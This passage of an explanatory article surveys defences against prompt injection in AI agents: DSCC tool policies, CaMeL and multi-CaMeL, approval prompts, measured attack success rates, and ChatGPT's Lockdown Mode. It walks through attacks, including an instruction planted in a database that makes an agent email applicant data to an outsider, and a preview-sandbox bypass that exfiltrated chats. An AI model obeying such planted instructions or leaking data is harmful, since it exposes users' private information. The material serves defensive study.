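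In this catalogue, DSCC does not let the policy for sending email combine with any other policy, in either mode, so an assistant like the bookkeeper's, which reads documents and sends email, could not start. Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing long jobs into smaller sessions, which is safe only if the labels follow any files that pass between them. Otherwise one session could leave data in a file for another to send.

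A second phase of DSCC labels each item when the agent opens it, because a tool's policy can't show which documents the agent will read. In one example, an agent reads public documents and then queries employees' salaries. When it then tries to upload data to a cloud service, DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session. Under the catalogue's labels, the first phase would have refused this set of tools at the start, so the example shows the second phase working alone. The researchers walked through three such scenarios but did not test DSCC against live attacks or measure how much useful work agents could still finish.

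They argue that it is better to be too strict, since a company can correct a policy that blocks legitimate work but cannot recover leaked data. This argument is persuasive for salary records but weaker for everyday work, where employees who find the approved agent useless may turn to one with no controls. Still, combinations are worth checking in some form. Schneider and colleagues cite a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

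### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the email

DSCC restricts which tools an agent can combine. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, allows risky combinations but prevents untrusted text from controlling how the agent uses them. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. A "privileged" model plans the task and never sees untrusted content, while a "quarantined" model reads that content and has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and enforces security rules.

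Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to send the March contract to the address in Priya's latest email.

1. The privileged model reads her request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds Priya's latest email, extracts an address, fetches the contract and sends it to that address.
2. The software runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted, but doesn't show it to the privileged model.
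3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. If the email contains a hidden order to forward every contract, the quarantined model cannot carry it out. At worst, it returns the attacker's address instead of the right one.
4. The address keeps the email's untrusted label, and the contract has a label stating who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the software compares these labels with the firm's policy. If contracts may go only to known contacts, it blocks an unfamiliar address or asks the bookkeeper to confirm it.

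Nothing in the email can add a step, because the privileged model finished the plan before any model read the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 paper that extends the design to agents that operate a screen, calls this protection control flow integrity. The paper explains that control flow integrity does not prevent data-flow attacks, in which malicious text changes the values that pass through a legitimate plan. Without the policy in step 5, the assistant would follow the plan exactly and still send the contract to the attacker.

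The labels therefore help only if a rule checks them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses a similar email task in a formal language and shows that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that the system labels as trusted. In its example, the recipient's address correctly keeps its untrusted label, but the policy checks only the subject and the body. To guard against contracts being sent to the wrong address, a firm would have to check the recipient as well.

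CaMeL also cannot easily handle a request whose steps depend on what an email says. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to read her mail and do whatever it requires, the privileged model cannot plan the steps from her request alone. In KnotScryer's email test, the user made this kind of request, and the agent sent contract details to the attacker. CaMeL would probably have prevented the theft, because it could not have done the job as asked.

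The design trusts the user's own instructions, so it would not have stopped Pentera if the privileged model had received the planted preferences. It also would not have stopped Costello, because ServiceNow had identified Costello as an administrator.

### CaMeL's results and its successors

The 2025 baseline for such designs comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and plants prompt injections in the content they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the designs eliminated nearly all the attacks with comparable performance on the tasks. Researchers have since found important gaps, especially where several agents work together.

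In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A coordinating agent received a request to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. It asked a database agent for the records and a notification agent to send the message. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

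The database agent and the coordinator both treated the text as untrusted, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator then included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added an email to the outsider. Each agent followed its own rules, but the untrusted label was lost when the coordinator passed the summary on.

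Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for labelled data. They tested this design, called multi-CaMeL, on an extended version of the AgentDojo benchmark.

| Protection | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The small gap between the last two figures does not show that the ordinary version is good enough, because most of the benchmark's attacks probably did not target the boundary between agents. The researchers' own attack shows that someone who understands that boundary can exploit it. They argue that almost any group of agents has this weakness if it handles untrusted data and protects each agent only individually. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested and tended to shrink as models improved.

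Another limit of CaMeL is that it checks its policies as individual tool calls occur, so it has no natural way to state a rule about a whole task. For example, a firm might want a rule that an agent which gives an outside auditor access to a folder must always revoke that access later. *CaMeLoT* (2026) addresses this by adding temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen before or after something else, or eventually.

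### Interface: approvals that people still read

Several of these designs end by asking a person for approval, which fails if the attacker can give it. The request should therefore appear somewhere the attacker can't write or click, such as the user's phone or a window that the operating system controls. It should show the exact action, including the recipient and any attachment, and each approval should cover only that action. If no one answers, the agent should do nothing. The user has to keep the phone nearby, and overnight work may have to wait until morning.

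A separate channel doesn't help if the user approves without reading. An assistant that asks 40 times each working day produces about 10,000 prompts a year, and perhaps none of them is malicious. The user learns that "allow" is always the right answer. Some people then turn the prompts off, as Claude's "Act without asking" mode permits. This leaves them with less protection than a few well-chosen prompts would.

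Slides from UT Austin recommend that agents ask for approval only before actions that reach the outside world or can't be undone, and do reversible work inside a sandbox without asking. For example, an agent would ask before publishing code or installing a package, but not before reading or editing files in the project. Uploads are the greatest concern, according to the slides, because "disclosure has no undo".

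This division is sensible except for edits to settings, start-up hooks and similar files, which should always need approval. A developer can undo an edit that turns off approval, but by then an attacker may already have run commands.

Even someone who reads an approval prompt carefully can approve something harmful, such as the program with a hidden connection in Oasis Security's attack. Approval works best when the prompt shows the danger, such as an unfamiliar address. A sandbox is a better defence against hidden code.

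### How often current models still comply

A model that always refused injected instructions would make many of these controls unnecessary, and the best models have improved quickly. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, the rate fell to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It also reports rates of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In Anthropic's browser tests, which covered 129 scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

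Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers, but it also reports that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models compared. Such refusals matter in attacks like Pentera's because the attacker writes as the account's owner.

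Anthropic's models are difficult to compare directly with OpenAI's and Google's current models. VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.8 noted that Anthropic separated its results by setting and that other developers did not. Results can differ greatly between settings, as they did for Opus 4.6. An older Gray Swan comparison found attack rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Both companies have since replaced those models, so the figure is weak evidence about the products people use today.

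A success rate can also look low because of how the tester counts. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and 26 of the 1,290 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%. But if each success occurred in a different scenario, the attacker succeeded in 20% of the scenarios. The second figure is usually the relevant one for a victim, because one success can be enough to steal the data.

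If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5, an older model, show how far this is from reality.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because attacks succeed on some tasks within a few attempts but keep failing on others. An attacker who can try many targets will still find the weak ones. If real inboxes resembled the test in which Opus 5 scored 2.0%, an attacker who sent 15 different emails to each of 1,000 employees would expect to succeed with about 20 of them.

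An adaptive attacker changes the attack after each failure. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. This is much more informative than testing against a fixed list of old attacks, but people may still invent techniques that the automated attacker lacks. Even zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes the scenarios are a fair sample of what the model will meet, and real attackers will look for situations that the sample missed.

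Better models are worth having because each time a model refuses, the attacker has to try again and the defender gets another chance to notice. But a company with many employees or very sensitive data also needs limits that still apply when the model fails.

### Lockdown Mode: closing exits by fixed rules

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode uses such limits against data theft. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode is optional, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

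In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only saved copies of web pages, so it cannot send private text to an attacker's server by browsing. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the mode's other changes.

| Feature | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
| --- | --- |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT cannot retrieve them |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor | Cannot use the network |
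| File downloads | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide |
| Memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, the coding agent | Unchanged |

The mode corresponds to removing property C in Meta's rule. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file or a saved web page can still reach the model and distort its answer, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out. EchoLeak sent data out through an image that the browser loads automatically, which is one of the routes the mode is meant to block.

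Willison (2026) approves of this approach because the limits do not depend on an AI system that a clever attacker could also deceive. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. The default product has other protections, but OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

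The mode turns off many of the features that make ChatGPT an agent. People who need those features for one task can turn the mode off for a single chat. But the mode leaves memory unchanged, so an instruction planted in memory during a locked chat might take effect later in an unlocked one. OpenAI doesn't describe such an attack, but a cautious user could also turn memory off.

In managed workspaces, the protection depends on which apps the administrator allows. OpenAI advises against allowing any app the organisation does not trust, and against letting even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might see. A comment on a public page, for instance, can carry data out as effectively as an email. An app with read-only access is less likely to be used to send data out, but it still gives an attacker more data to steal.

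The security company Check Point found that Lockdown Mode did not adequately cover the previews that ChatGPT can display of web pages it has written as code. These previews run in a sandbox, but Check Point found that their content could open a window outside it and send out chat data. In the desktop application, this could happen without a click, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

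The weakness was in ordinary software, so the attack did not require persuading a model to ignore Lockdown Mode. OpenAI had said that the saved web pages kept live requests from leaving its network. But a preview runs in the application on the user's device, so its requests can reach the internet without passing through OpenAI's servers. A boundary protects data only if it covers every component that can both read the data and make a connection.

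It is safer to block all outgoing connections at a point that every component must use, and then allow the few the product needs, than to switch off risky features one at a time. Switching them off requires a complete list of risky features, and each new feature can make that list out of date. On an employee's laptop, the block could be in the operating system or the company's network filter, where it would also cover features that OpenAI adds later. It would still have to let ChatGPT reach OpenAI, and an attacker could try to use that connection, for example by having an allowed app post the data somewhere public.
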